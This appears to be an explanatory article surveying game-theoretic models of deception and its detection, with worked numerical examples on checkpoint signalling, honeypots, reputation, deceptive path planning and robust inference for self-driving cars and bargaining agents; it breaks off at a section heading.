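Suppose a guard signals once to an approaching party. Benign parties always comply. A hostile party can comply too, or it can rush the checkpoint and reveal itself. Letting a hostile party through is four times as bad as stopping a benign one, so the guard stops the party if the probability that it is hostile is above 0.2. A hostile party that complies gains 1 if the guard lets it through and loses 1 if the guard stops it. One that rushes loses only 0.5, perhaps because it does a little damage before the guard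 can react. All these figures are assumed.

If the prior probability that a party is hostile is below 0.2, every hostile party complies and the guard lets everyone through. Because hostile and harmless parties act the same way (pooling), the guard's belief stays at the prior, which is too low to justify stopping anyone.

Above 0.2, the only equilibrium is one in which some attackers comply and some rush. If they all complied, the guard would stop everyone who complied, and attackers would do better to rush. If they all rushed, the guard would know that anyone who complied was benign, and attackers would do better to comply.

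Attackers comply just often enough to leave the guard's belief at the threshold. Stopping a complying party and letting it through then cost the guard the same on average, so it is willing to choose at random. For a prior p and a threshold t,

share of hostile parties that comply = t/(1 − t) × (1 − p)/p.

If the prior probability that a party is hostile is 0.5, 25% of attackers comply. Of 1,000 parties, 125 attackers and all 500 benign parties comply, so 20% of the compliant parties (125 of 625) are attackers.

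The guard's random choice must also leave attackers with no preference between complying and not complying. If the guard lets through a share s of those who comply, complying is worth s − (1 − s) to an attacker, which equals −0.5 when s is 25%. Benign parties all comply, and the guard can't tell them from complying attackers, so it stops 75% of them too.

| Prior | Hostile parties that comply | Benign parties stopped | Hostile parties let through |
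|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 75% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 75% | 2% |

A small change in the prior can therefore greatly affect benign parties. Raising it from 0.19 to 0.21 increases the share of them that the guard stops from zero to three-quarters.

The signal does not help the guard here, even though three in four attackers give themselves away. Suppose each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 4. At a prior of 0.5, the guard stops 375 benign parties and lets about 31 attackers through, for a total loss of 500 per 1,000 parties. The loss would be the same if the guard stopped everyone without signalling.

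The guard would do better if it could commit to a policy in advance. If it promised to let through only 24% of complying parties, complying would be worth −0.52 to an attacker, and every attacker would rush. The guard would then stop all the attackers and 380 benign parties, for a loss of 380. But the promise would be hard to keep, because once every attacker rushes, the guard knows that each complying party is benign and has no reason to stop it.

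Harsher treatment of attackers who rush also has a perverse effect, because it makes complying more tempting. If rushing were worth −0.9 to attackers instead of −0.5, the guard would have to stop 95% of complying parties so that attackers don't prefer complying to rushing. The share of attackers who comply would stay at 25%, because it depends on the guard's payoffs and not the attackers'.

*Hiding in plain sight* (Basuchoudhary and Razzolini, 2006) models a similar problem as a signalling game. A security agency must infer from an observable signal whether a visa applicant or airline passenger is a terrorist, while a terrorist organisation tries to get past the agency.

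### Deception that leaves traces

An attacker who complies in the single encounter looks exactly like a benign party, but in practice deception often leaves traces. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that raises an alarm more often when a party misrepresents its type than when it is honest. The detector can be a device, such as a phishing filter, or the tendency of liars to give themselves away. Detecting deception ranges from impossible, if alarms are equally likely in both cases, to certain, if the detector never errs.

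Their case study is about computer networks. An intruder finds a machine that may be a real production system or a honeypot, and must decide whether to attack or withdraw. The intruder is the observer, and the honeypot is the hostile type. Real machines usually look busy and honeypots idle, but the network's owner can run a program that makes either look like the other. The intruder may notice signs of the program, such as traffic that all comes from one automated source. The disguise itself carries no penalty for the owner, who wants the intruder to attack honeypots and leave real systems alone.

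In the worked example, the detector raises an alarm for 90% of disguised machines and 30% of undisguised ones. The intruder gains 15 from guessing right when the machine is real and 22 when it is a honeypot. The intruder should therefore withdraw if the probability of a honeypot exceeds 15/(15 + 22), or about 41%. The equilibrium depends on the prior, the share of machines that are honeypots.

| Share of honeypots | What the owner does | What the intruder does |
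|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Makes all machines look busy, or all look idle | Always attacks |
| 9% to 19% | Makes all machines look busy | Always attacks |
| 19% to 67% | Disguises some machines of each kind | Uses both appearance and alarms |
| 67% to 83% | Makes all machines look idle | Always withdraws |
| Above 83% | Makes all machines look busy, or all look idle | Always withdraws |

At the extremes, the intruder ignores alarms because they are too weak to change its decision. Suppose that 5% of machines are honeypots and that all machines look busy. Only the honeypots are disguised, and an alarm is three times as likely from a honeypot as from a real machine. An alarm then raises the probability of a honeypot from 5% to 14%, still far below the 41% needed to deter the intruder, so it attacks anyway.

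When 15% of machines are honeypots, an alarm on a busy machine raises the probability that it is a honeypot to 35%, and the intruder still attacks. But the owner can no longer make all machines look idle. The real machines would then be the disguised ones, so the detector would be seven times as likely to stay silent on a honeypot as on a real machine. Silence would raise the probability of a honeypot to 55%, and the intruder would withdraw. Once the detector affects the intruder's decision, the owner can gain by changing how one kind of machine looks, and the arrangement breaks down.

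In the middle range, the owner has a reason to deviate whichever appearance it chooses for all its machines. Suppose they all look busy and the intruder believes an appearance unless the alarm sounds. A honeypot disguised as busy fools the intruder only 10% of the time. One left looking idle would fool the intruder 30% of the time, whenever a false alarm made it look like a disguised real machine. The owner would therefore stop disguising honeypots. Pawlick and colleagues prove that the owner gains from some such deviation however the intruder would react to an idle-looking machine. Complete honesty is not stable either, because the intruder would believe every appearance and the owner would then start to lie.

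### Mixing honesty and disguise

The owner and the intruder must therefore both randomise, as in the single encounter. At a prior of 40%, the owner disguises about 24% of its real machines and 26% of its honeypots. Of 1,000 machines, 600 are real and 400 are honeypots:

| What the intruder sees | Real machines | Honeypots | Share of honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, no alarm | 319 | 10 | 3% |
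| Busy, alarm | 137 | 93 | 41% |
| Idle, no alarm | 15 | 208 | 93% |
| Idle, alarm | 131 | 89 | 41% |

If there is no alarm, the intruder trusts what it sees. An alarm leaves the intruder exactly at its threshold whether the machine looks busy or idle, and the intruder then acts against that appearance five times in six.

These disguise rates follow from the derivation in the paper's appendix. The formulas in the theorem itself seem to be misprinted, and give rates of about 12% and 13%. At those rates, an alarm on a busy machine would leave the probability of a honeypot at 23%, and the intruder would attack without hesitation. Only the appendix's equations reproduce the disguise rates that the paper reports for a prior of 28%.

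In this equilibrium the intruder guesses wrong a quarter of the time about either kind of machine, whether or not the owner disguises it. Pawlick and colleagues prove that the owner cannot lower the intruder's average payoff by departing from its equilibrium strategy. This guarantee is useful to an observer who doubts that its opponent is fully rational. The detector also reduces the intruder's average loss, compared with perfect knowledge, from 8.8 to 4.45. Without any evidence, the intruder's best policy at this prior would be to attack every machine.

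### Which detectors help, and whom

Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if it flags honest parties more often than it misses deceptive ones, and conservative if the reverse is true. They prove that aggressive detectors lead to honest signals at least half the time, and conservative ones at most half the time, when both kinds of correct guess are worth the same. The theorem covers the three middle ranges of the prior, where the equilibrium is unique.

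For example, one detector might flag 90% of deceptive signals and 30% of honest ones, while another flags 70% of deceptive signals and 10% of honest ones. The paper's measure of quality is the gap between these two rates, which is 60 percentage points for both detectors. In the middle range, about 75% of signals are honest with the first detector and about 25% with the second.

The observer guesses wrong 25% of the time with either detector, because when most signals are false it can often infer the truth by reversing them. It therefore does not necessarily learn more when signals are more honest. An honest convention matters most to people who value truthful communication for its own sake, or who must rely on a signal without knowing the convention.

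The paper's other findings about detectors come from numerical experiments, and the researchers leave formal proofs to future work. The observer never did worse with a higher-quality detector and, for a given quality, did best when the two error rates were equal. With rates of 80% and 20%, also 60 points apart, the observer in the middle range would guess wrong only 20% of the time.

The deceiver can also gain when the other side has a better detector. In a numerical example by Pawlick and colleagues, the deceiver is the owner of a set of machines, some of which are honeypots. The owner did best against the most accurate of three detectors when 10% of the machines were honeypots, and against the least accurate when 40% were. The example doesn't show how often better detection helps the deceiver.

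A poor detector can make an intruder reckless. When one machine in ten is a honeypot, an intruder with the 90% and 30% detector ignores its alarms and attacks everything. If the detector erred only 5% of the time in each direction, the intruder would heed the alarms. Out of 1,000 machines, the intruder would wrongly avoid 45 real ones and correctly avoid 95 honeypots. The owner gains if sparing a real machine is worth more than about 2.1 times as much as luring the intruder into a honeypot.

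### When benign parties want recognition

A serious objection to applying the model at a checkpoint is that a benign traveller wants the guard to recognise it as benign, whereas the network's owner wants the intruder to misread both kinds of machine. A survey by Pawlick (2017), *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, describes a signalling game in which benign and malicious senders have separate payoffs and so can want different things.

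The single encounter at the checkpoint already has this feature. To show what a detector changes, this version adds one that sounds more often for a complying attacker than for a benign party. Benign parties still always comply, and hostile parties comply or rush. The prior is 0.5 and the other assumed figures stay the same. The guard again loses 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss.

| Alarm rates for complying parties (hostile, benign) | Hostile parties that comply | Benign parties stopped | Hostile parties let through | Guard's cost per 1,000 parties |
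|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 25% | 75% | 6% | 500 |
| 70%, 10% | 75% | 25% | 19% | 500 |
| 80%, 20% | 6% | 19% | 2% | 125 |
| 90%, 30% | 8% | 25% | 2% | 167 |

Benign parties gain a lot from every detector in the table, even the one that wrongly flags 30% of them, because the guard can concentrate on flagged parties. Without a detector, the guard has to stop most complying parties to deter hostile parties from imitating benign ones.

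The guard itself gains nothing from the 70% detector. Attackers will comply if doing so gives them more than a 25% chance of getting through, and this detector misses 30% of those who comply. Stopping everyone who sets it off won't deter attackers from complying, so the guard must also stop some parties who don't set it off. The two more sensitive detectors miss fewer than 25% of complying attackers, so the threat of being stopped after an alarm keeps most attackers from complying.

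Equal error rates are no longer best for the observer. A detector with a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has the same 60-point gap, but would lower the guard's loss to about 105. The best balance now depends on how often the detector must catch imitators to deter them, which depends on what attackers gain by rushing.

Even a good detector doesn't separate the types completely. If every attacker rushed, every alarm triggered by a complying party would be false. The guard would learn to ignore alarms, and attackers would start complying again. Complete separation would require imitation itself to lower an attacker's payoff. In this example, complying would have to lower it by more than 1.5, for instance through delay, for the attacker to prefer rushing even when the guard let every complying party through.

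### Good conduct before a betrayal

A party that meets the observer repeatedly can behave well at first to exploit the observer's trust later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an observer who must decide whether to trust a party whose motives are uncertain, and who can learn about that party's reliability only from its actions. It explains why a party can benefit from building a reputation for reliability, and when it benefits from exploiting that reputation. In the model, a friend always tells the truth, while an enemy, whose interests are opposed to the observer's, sometimes tells the truth to gain credibility and sometimes lies to use it.

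A simplified example with two meetings and assumed figures shows how strongly good conduct indicates that a party is benign. Suppose a benign party never cheats. A hostile party can cheat at the first meeting and gain 1, but this exposes it and the observer never trusts it again. If it behaves well and the observer trusts it at the second meeting, it can cheat then and gain 5. The observer initially puts the probability that the party is hostile at 10%, and trusts any party for which that probability is below 20%.

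Every hostile party behaves well at the first meeting, because it prefers a payoff of 5 later to 1 now. Since benign parties behave well too, the likelihood ratio of good conduct is 1, and the observer's belief that the party is hostile stays at 10%. The observer then trusts everyone, and one party in ten betrays it.

If the prizes are reversed, with 5 at the first meeting and 1 at the second, a hostile party cheats at once, so anyone who behaves well at the first meeting must be benign. The same good conduct is stronger evidence here because a hostile party would have to give up a larger prize to imitate it. Good conduct at low stakes is therefore weak evidence of good intentions when higher stakes lie ahead.

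If the prior probability of hostility is 50%, and the larger prize again comes second, good conduct is informative but earns little trust. Hostile parties behave well 25% of the time, so good conduct lowers the observer's belief that a party is hostile to 20%. The observer then trusts one in five of the parties that behaved well, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 is worth the same to an attacker as a certain gain of 1. If the later prize were 50 and the observer's threshold stayed the same, it would trust only one in fifty, so benign parties would almost never be trusted at the second meeting despite behaving perfectly at the first.

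An observer who can arrange the meetings may be able to avoid this by dividing the later prize of 5 among five meetings, each worth 1. If the observer can detect cheating after each meeting, a hostile party can take only 1 before it is exposed. This doesn't work when the prize can't be divided, as with access to a building that an attacker needs to enter only once.

### When benign parties distort their behaviour

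In Sobel's model, the friend is always truthful. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) lets the friend choose to lie as well. An adviser recommends one of two options to a decision maker, who later learns which was right and then consults the same adviser about a new question. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad adviser always favours the same option, whatever the facts.

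In any equilibrium where the first recommendation is informative, the bad adviser recommends its favoured option more often than the good adviser does. Recommending that option therefore damages an adviser's reputation, even if the recommendation proves right. A good adviser who wants the decision maker to listen next time has a reason to recommend the other option against its own judgement. One of Morris's examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism and didn't want to appear so.

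If future influence matters enough to the good adviser, the first recommendation conveys no information. To look different from the bad adviser, the good adviser avoids the suspect option so consistently that choosing it would be very damaging. The bad adviser then stops choosing it too, so both behave alike.

Similarly, a traveller running to a checkpoint to report an accident might stop at the guard's signal for fear of looking like an attacker. If attackers stop too, the guard learns nothing from the stop about whether the traveller is hostile, and hears about the accident later. If benign parties always comply, as assumed earlier, they may do so as much from caution as from good intentions.

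Morris also finds benefits in judging advisers by what they say. It makes bad advisers less biased in the first round, and it helps the decision maker tell good advisers from bad ones before the second round. Which effect is largest depends on the numerical values assumed. In some cases, the decision maker would do better to commit in advance to ignoring what the first recommendation reveals about the adviser.

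### Choosing a route that hides the destination

When deception requires physical movement, a detour takes time, so an attacker must decide whether misleading the defender is worth the delay. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker moving through a network of paths towards one of two sites. The defender knows how likely each site is to be the target, but not which one it is. At every step, the defender sends supplies to one site and can't move them later. The attacker wants as few supplies as possible at its real target when it arrives.

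If the defender knew the target, it would send all its supplies there and the attacker would take the shortest path. The supplies at the target would then equal the length of that path. Any shortfall from that amount is the attacker's gain from keeping its target secret.

In the equilibrium that the researchers construct, the defender tracks the closest the attacker has come to the likelier site. If a step reduces that distance by the step's full length, the defender supplies the likelier site. If a step reduces it by half the step's length, the defender supplies that site with probability one half. If a step doesn't reduce it, the defender supplies the other site. An attacker bound for the likelier site must eventually cover the whole distance, so it meets the same amount of supplies on average whichever route it takes, provided it doesn't pass through the other site on the way.

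An attacker bound for the likelier site does equally well with or without a detour, so it is willing to choose its route at random. Its detours help conceal an attacker bound for the less likely site. In one example, the prior probabilities of the two sites are 60% and 40%, so out of 100 attackers, 60 would be bound for the likelier site and 40 for the other. A third of the 60 turn off early and reveal their target, while the remaining 40 follow the same route as the 40 bound for the other site. A defender who sees an attacker on the shared route therefore assigns a 50% probability to each site, and at that probability supplying either site is equally good.

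A defender playing the equilibrium strategy put an average of 11.4 units of supplies at the real target. A defender who assumed that attackers head efficiently for their goals averaged 11.0 against the same attacker. The gain from allowing for deception was modest in this example, and the two defenders did equally well on grids without obstacles.

From some starting points, deception has no value, and the attacker's best strategy is to take the direct path to its target. Any route that kept the defender uncertain would hurt the attacker more than the uncertainty helped. The researchers also simulated 200 grids at each of several obstacle densities. As density increased, deception became less valuable on average, but its value also varied more. Some obstacles separated the routes to the two sites early, while others kept them together for longer.

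The simulations also included attackers that were always ambiguous and others that always feigned the wrong target. Both did worse than the equilibrium attacker, but ambiguity worked better than feigning.

### Deceiving an attacker about what to attack

Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, reversed the roles. Their defender knows which of several assets is real and chooses where to send resources at each step. The attacker watches these choices as it moves and tries to work out which asset to attack. The researchers call deception purposeful when the defender uses it only because it improves the final result. They contrast this with methods that reward a separate measure of deception and can deceive at the expense of the task.

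The example uses a four-by-four grid with two assets, A and B. Asset A is real with probability 20% and B with probability 80%. The defender gains 1 for each step it spends reinforcing the real asset before the attacker reaches either asset, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's.

If A is real, the defender reinforces it on the first step 71% of the time and the decoy, B, 29% of the time. If B is real, the defender reinforces A 16% of the time. An attacker that sees resources go to A therefore raises its belief that A is real from 20% to about 53%. In the case the researchers examine, the defender then reinforces A for the next two steps whichever asset is real, so the attacker learns nothing more from those choices.

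The attacker reaches the point where the routes to A and B part with its belief still at 53%. The defender's payoffs from there are:

| Attacker's choice | If A is real | If B is real | Average at a belief of 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | −19 | 1 | −9.6 |
| Go to B | 4 | −25 | −9.6 |

The two choices are equally good for the attacker, so the defender has left it with a belief that favours neither. Sending resources to the decoy when A is real prevents the attacker from relying on what it has seen, although the move looks wasteful.

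The defender's average payoff over the whole game is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if both sides knew which asset was real, so private information improves the defender's result by 19%. This result comes from one small game of at most ten steps or so. The method finds an exact equilibrium by solving two linear programs, but their size can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

The researchers also tested what happens when one side departs from the equilibrium. A defender that always reinforced the real asset would still average −16.68 against the equilibrium attacker, because that attacker doesn't assume the reinforced asset is the real one. But if the attacker learned that the defender was always honest, it could identify the real asset at the first step and go straight to it, lowering the defender's payoff to −20.6.

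## Inference that withstands unforeseen deception

An observer who plays an equilibrium strategy prepares for an opponent who reasons perfectly. Many real opponents don't, and an observer who knows their habits can exploit them. But that knowledge may be wrong, or the opponent may have shown those habits on purpose to mislead the observer.

For the single encounter at the checkpoint, we assume that half of the parties are hostile and that the guard loses 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss. In equilibrium, a quarter of attackers comply with the signal and the rest rush, while the guard stops three in four of the parties that comply. The table gives the guard's loss per 1,000 parties, under the same assumptions, if attackers behave in other ways.

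| What the guard does with parties that comply | All attackers rush | A quarter comply | All attackers comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets them all through | 0 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Stops three in four (equilibrium) | 375 | 500 | 875 |
| Stops them all | 500 | 500 | 500 |

If attackers on this road always rush, a guard who knows this loses nothing, while the equilibrium guard still stops 375 innocent parties for no benefit. If the attackers then learn to comply, the guard who relied on their rushing loses 2,000.

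The safest policy here is to stop everyone, but that is not the equilibrium. Equilibrium play protects against the worst case only in two-player zero-sum games such as poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *StratFormer* (2026) describes the choice in those games between playing the equilibrium and playing the best reply to a model of a particular opponent. No opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average, but it may win less than it could from a weak player. The best reply wins more if the model is right, but an opponent who doesn't match the model may be able to exploit it heavily.

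A cautious agent need not give up every chance to exploit weak opponents. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak players and let it take earlier hands into account. It learned to exploit weak players, including kinds it had not met in training, and did no worse against equilibrium opponents. However, this result does not cover strong players who pretend to be weak.

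Researchers have tried several ways to keep the benefits of an opponent model while limiting the harm when an opponent departs from it.

### Unpredictable probes

A guard who chooses probes by a fixed rule can be easy to manipulate. In their 2019 experiments, Shen and How compared their own guard with one that gave hand signals while its suspicion was low, switched to the loudspeaker when its suspicion rose, and never fired a flare. An attacker who can work out how suspicious the guard is can advance while suspicion is low and stand still when it is high.

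Suppose a guard starts with a 10% belief that the approaching party is hostile, gives ten hand signals and expects undisguised attackers, as in the earlier examples. The attacker stands still whenever the belief is above 20%, so it repeats a pattern of advancing twice and staying once. The belief climbs to 36%, drops to 9%, climbs again and ends at 13%. The attacker gains 7 units, 3 more than the average traveller, and the belief never exceeds 50%. If the third probe had been a flare and the attacker had kept advancing, the belief would have jumped from 36% to 84%.

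Shen and How made their guard less predictable with soft Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning that adds a bonus for randomness to the usual reward. The guard chooses each probe with a probability proportional to

e^(Q/σ),

where Q is the total reward the guard expects after using that probe, and σ sets how much randomness is worth. They used a σ of 0.25. A probe worth 0.25 more than another is then 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one worth 1 more is about 55 times as likely. The guard therefore randomises mainly between probes of similar value, where doing so loses it little. With the rough first-round values worked out earlier (0.26 for the hand signal, 0.32 for the loudspeaker and 0.40 for the flare), it would use the hand signal a quarter of the time, the loudspeaker just under a third and the flare 44%.

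They also trained the guard against attackers with many different levels of rationality and deception. They then tested it on two attackers unlike any it had trained against:

- A learning attacker trained itself against the guard and could see the guard's belief. Its reward combined harm to the guard's score with progress towards the checkpoint, in proportions that the researchers varied.
- A scripted attacker stood still after a hand signal or loudspeaker message if the guard's belief was above a set level, and advanced otherwise. After a flare, it always advanced.

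The new guard did slightly better than the comparison guard against the learning attacker at every setting, and much better against the scripted attacker. Shen and How noticed that its advantage tended to grow as the attacker's behaviour moved further from the model used in training, and concluded that the method works well against unexpected behaviour.

The test doesn't show that randomness was responsible. The scripted attacker never faked its response to a flare, so any guard that fired flares had a good chance of exposing it. A guard that randomises will sometimes fire flares because it gives every probe some chance, whereas the comparison guard never fired one. A guard that fired a flare every third round might have done just as well. The comparison guard was also poorly prepared for this attacker, because it allowed for errors of typically only about three percentage points in the attacker's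 reaction probabilities, and the script departed from those probabilities altogether.

The measure of success is another weakness. The paper's "true positive rate" is an average final belief, as explained earlier. The researchers report no false alarm rate, so a guard that came to suspect everyone would also have scored well. They also did not test an equilibrium guard, so it is unclear whether a reasonable opponent model does better than equilibrium play at the checkpoint.

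Randomizing the probes has a more basic limit in this game. The attacker sees each probe before reacting, so an attacker who can fake the right reaction to every probe doesn't need to know which one comes next. Unpredictability helps more when an attacker has to prepare in advance, as the airport passengers did when they rehearsed a cover story without knowing what the agent would ask.

### Training against many opponents

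An observer that trains against one opponent tends to learn that opponent's quirks. Shen and How tried to prevent this in their separate paper on the tagging game, in which an officer must decide whether a cloaked stranger is an enemy worth tagging. The officer trained against four versions of the opponent, ranging from short-sighted to far-sighted, and an evolutionary algorithm generated further variants for them to learn from. A search added, removed and swapped versions to find a set that made the officer hard to exploit without slowing training too much.

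In a demanding test, Shen and How froze the officer's strategy and then trained a new opponent against it. The table gives the officer's average rewards, where higher is better. The rewards are negative partly because the officer loses points for being far from the stranger.

| How the officer keeps track | Opponents in training | Reward in training | Reward against the new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
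| Explicit belief | Many, with the search for a good set | −13.2 | −14.4 |
| Explicit belief | Many, without the search | −15.0 | −15.6 |
| Explicit belief | One | −11.8 | −16.5 |
| Recurrent network | Many, with the search | −16.5 | −17.7 |
| Recurrent network | One | −17.2 | −16.8 |

A recurrent network is a neural network with a memory. It has no explicit belief or opponent model and must learn what to store in that memory.

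The officer trained against a single opponent did best in training but lost 4.7 points against a new one, while the officer with the broadest training lost only 1.2. An explicit belief raised the score by 3.3 points for an officer with broad training, but by only 0.3 for one trained against a single opponent, which is too little to mean much. This makes sense, because the officer updates its belief using a model of the opponent, so the belief can only be as good as that model.

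Shen and How also gave the new opponent the same degree of foresight as one of the training opponents. The officer trained only against that training opponent still did significantly worse against the new one than it had in training. Two opponents with identical settings can learn different strategies, so an observer can't prepare for an opponent's strategy just by knowing its goals and how far ahead it plans.

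These rewards combine everything that happens in the game, so they can't be converted into the officer's detection rate for enemies and its false alarm rate for allies.

Another weakness is that the officer trains against many opponents but updates its belief with a single model that averages them. The guard in Shen and How's checkpoint game does the same. Suppose half of all attackers walk through 90% of flares and the other half imitate travellers perfectly, walking through 10%. The average attacker then walks through 50%. The table compares a guard who uses that average with one who models the two types separately, both starting from an assumed prior of 10%.

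| Flares obeyed in a row | Belief using the average attacker | Belief keeping the two sorts apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 5.3% |

Five obeyed flares nearly rule out an undisguised attacker, but they don't help distinguish a traveller from a perfect imitator. If a guard treats undisguised attackers and imitators as separate types, the estimated probability that the party is hostile therefore falls no lower than 5.3%. The average model instead treats the attacker as if it chose its style afresh in every round, so it counts each obeyed flare as new evidence of innocence.

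Shen and How considered having the checkpoint guard estimate how rational and deceptive the attacker is, as well as its type. They decided against it because the calculation takes a lot of computation and a real attacker might not match any setting of their formula. These are fair objections to precise estimates, but even two or three rough categories would prevent the mistake in the table.

### Planning for a belief that others can manipulate

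In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead have the observer plan for the possibility that the other party will try to mislead it. Their observer is a self-driving car approaching someone who is crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction across the road, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 metres per second but only in one direction. The car has to drive very cautiously if it always guards against both, but planning only for the likelier type is dangerous when the person turns out to be the other.

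Their car ignores movements unique to a type only while it assigns that type a probability below a threshold, which was 20% for the choice between pedestrian and rider. If the probability rises above the threshold again, the car immediately resumes guarding against those movements.

Unlike other methods, this one has the car plan for these changes in advance. The car treats its own belief as part of the situation, alongside everyone's position and speed. For each movement the person might make, it works out how its belief would shift and what the person could do next. It plans for an opponent who chooses the most harmful of the movements that still seem plausible, including movements that only serve to mislead.

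If the car starts from a situation that an exact calculation rates as safe, the method guarantees that it can reach its destination without an accident, provided the person never makes a movement that is possible only for types the car is currently ignoring.

At a checkpoint, this condition could exclude the most dangerous attack. Suppose a guard stops preparing for a rush whenever the probability of hostility is below 2%. An attacker who obeys one flare lowers it from 10% to 1.2%, and the guard relaxes. The guarantee then holds only if the attacker doesn't rush until the probability is back above 2%, but an attacker who obeyed the flare to gain the guard's trust would rush while the guard was relaxed. A threshold of zero would remove the problem, but the guard would always have to prepare for a rush from everyone.

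Hu and colleagues tested what happens when the opponent breaks the condition, using a simplified version of the problem that they could solve almost exactly. When the condition held, the car using the new method had no failures in 1,000 trials and took 4.7 seconds on average to complete its task. A car that always guarded against both types also had no failures, but took 6.3 seconds. When the person could also make movements typical of types that the car considered as little as 5% likely, the new method failed in 3.3% of trials.

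The full version of the problem added nine places the person might be heading for, and was too complex to solve exactly. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find approximate solutions and ran 1,000 trials against each opponent. The table gives the share of trials in which the car hit the person or left the road.

| Car's method | Deceptive opponent that keeps the condition | Deceptive opponent that can break it | Person simply heading somewhere |
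|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the likeliest type | 40.7% | 62.5% | 10.3% |
| Ignores unlikely types but doesn't foresee changes in belief | 31.2% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Guards against every type | 22.3% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Ignores unlikely types and foresees changes in belief | 5.7% | 36.4% | 0.5% |

The new method was much safer than the others while the opponent kept the condition. It still failed in 5.7% of those trials, which was possible because the guarantee doesn't cover approximate solutions. When the opponent could break the condition, the new method's failure rate rose more than sixfold, and guarding against every type became the safest choice. But with that approach, the car had an accident or ran out of time in about 84% of trials against either deceptive opponent.

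In one trial, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider, so the car couldn't tell which it was facing. The car turned left as a test, and the person's next movement showed that they were a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian couldn't get back across the road quickly, the car then turned right and passed safely in front. Nobody had programmed this test. It arose because the car's planning took account of its future beliefs, and therefore of how to improve them.

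### Measuring how often the inference fails

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, set out to replace the condition with a measured failure rate. The paper studies the same driving problem and uses the 2023 method as a safety filter, which lets the car drive normally and overrides it only when its next move would be too risky. The simulated opponent had learned to delay identification by keeping the car's belief split almost evenly between pedestrian and rider.

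Hu simulated 20,000 encounters with this opponent, each starting from a situation that the filter rated as safe by some margin. Of these, 438 ended in failure. If the true failure rate were above 2.66%, so few failures would occur in less than about one in 100,000 such experiments. The paper therefore certifies the car as safe in at least 97.34% of encounters of this kind.

The breakdown of the failures shows how much depends on the car's inference:

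| Did the person keep to movements the car was guarding against? | Encounters | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |
| No | 475 | 338 | 71% |

More than three-quarters of the failures came from the 2.4% of encounters in which the person did something the car had ruled out. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, from the starting situation, whether the car's inference would remain valid. If the classifier predicts that it won't, the car returns control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious method. This happened in just under 5% of cases. In 20,000 new encounters that the classifier accepted, failures fell to 107 and the certified safety level rose to 99.21%. In 101 of those 107 failures, the person had still done something the car had ruled out.

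The certificate applies only to the simulated opponent. Hu argues that this opponent is a hard test because it has learned to exploit the car, so most people would be less dangerous. This argument is reasonable for ordinary road users but less reassuring about a deceiver with a new strategy, who might behave unexpectedly in exactly the situations where the classifier has learned to trust the inference. The method also assumes that using the filter doesn't change how people behave, which would be false for an opponent who studied the filter.

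### Noticing that no model fits

Bayes' rule compares an observer's models with each other but doesn't test whether any of them fits the evidence well. Suppose a party obeys ten hand signals in a row. A traveller is about 60 million times as likely to do this as an undisguised attacker, so the guard becomes practically certain that the party is harmless. Yet only one traveller in 165 would obey all ten. A guard who also checked how well each model fits would have reason to suspect a kind of party that none of the models describes.

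In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) built an observer that makes this check. They assume that the deceiver reasons more deeply than the observer and can therefore simulate the observer's thinking. The observer can't do the same, so it can't work out what the deceiver is doing, but it may still notice that something is wrong.

Their main test is a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. The receiver knows of senders who make random offers and of senders who bargain, starting low and raising their offers after a rejection. Rejecting a bargainer's low offers leads to higher ones, but rejecting a random sender's offer doesn't affect later offers, so the receiver accepts whatever a random sender offers.

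A deceiver can exploit this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer that a bargainer would hardly ever make, and offers much less from then on. The receiver stays convinced that the sender is random, because a random sender is as likely to produce a string of low offers as any other sequence. The deceiver keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

The anomaly detector compares the sender with every type the receiver knows, in two ways:

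- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type and measures how much a standard file-compression program can shrink them. If the real sequence shrinks far more than the simulated ones, it is too repetitive to have come from that type.
- **Expected reward.** The receiver checks whether its total earnings so far are within the range it would expect from that type.

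Once a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game, whereas the self-driving car can always bring a type back. When no type is left, the receiver abandons its beliefs and rejects every further offer, so both players get nothing.

The deceiver knows exactly how the detector works and can avoid triggering it for a while. To do so, it must vary its offers and make enough generous ones to keep the receiver's earnings plausible. The detector therefore limits what the deceiver can take even without raising an alarm. In the settings the researchers illustrate, the detector cut the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

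A smaller gap doesn't always leave the receiver better off. Without the detector, the deceiver gave the receiver about 0.1 per round. When the deceiver was willing to settle for a small share, the detector's best settings roughly doubled this amount, but some others cut it by more than half. When the deceiver wanted at least half of the money, the receiver gained only at the loosest settings tested. At the other settings, the detector soon ended the bargaining and both players lost.

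### The price of false triggers

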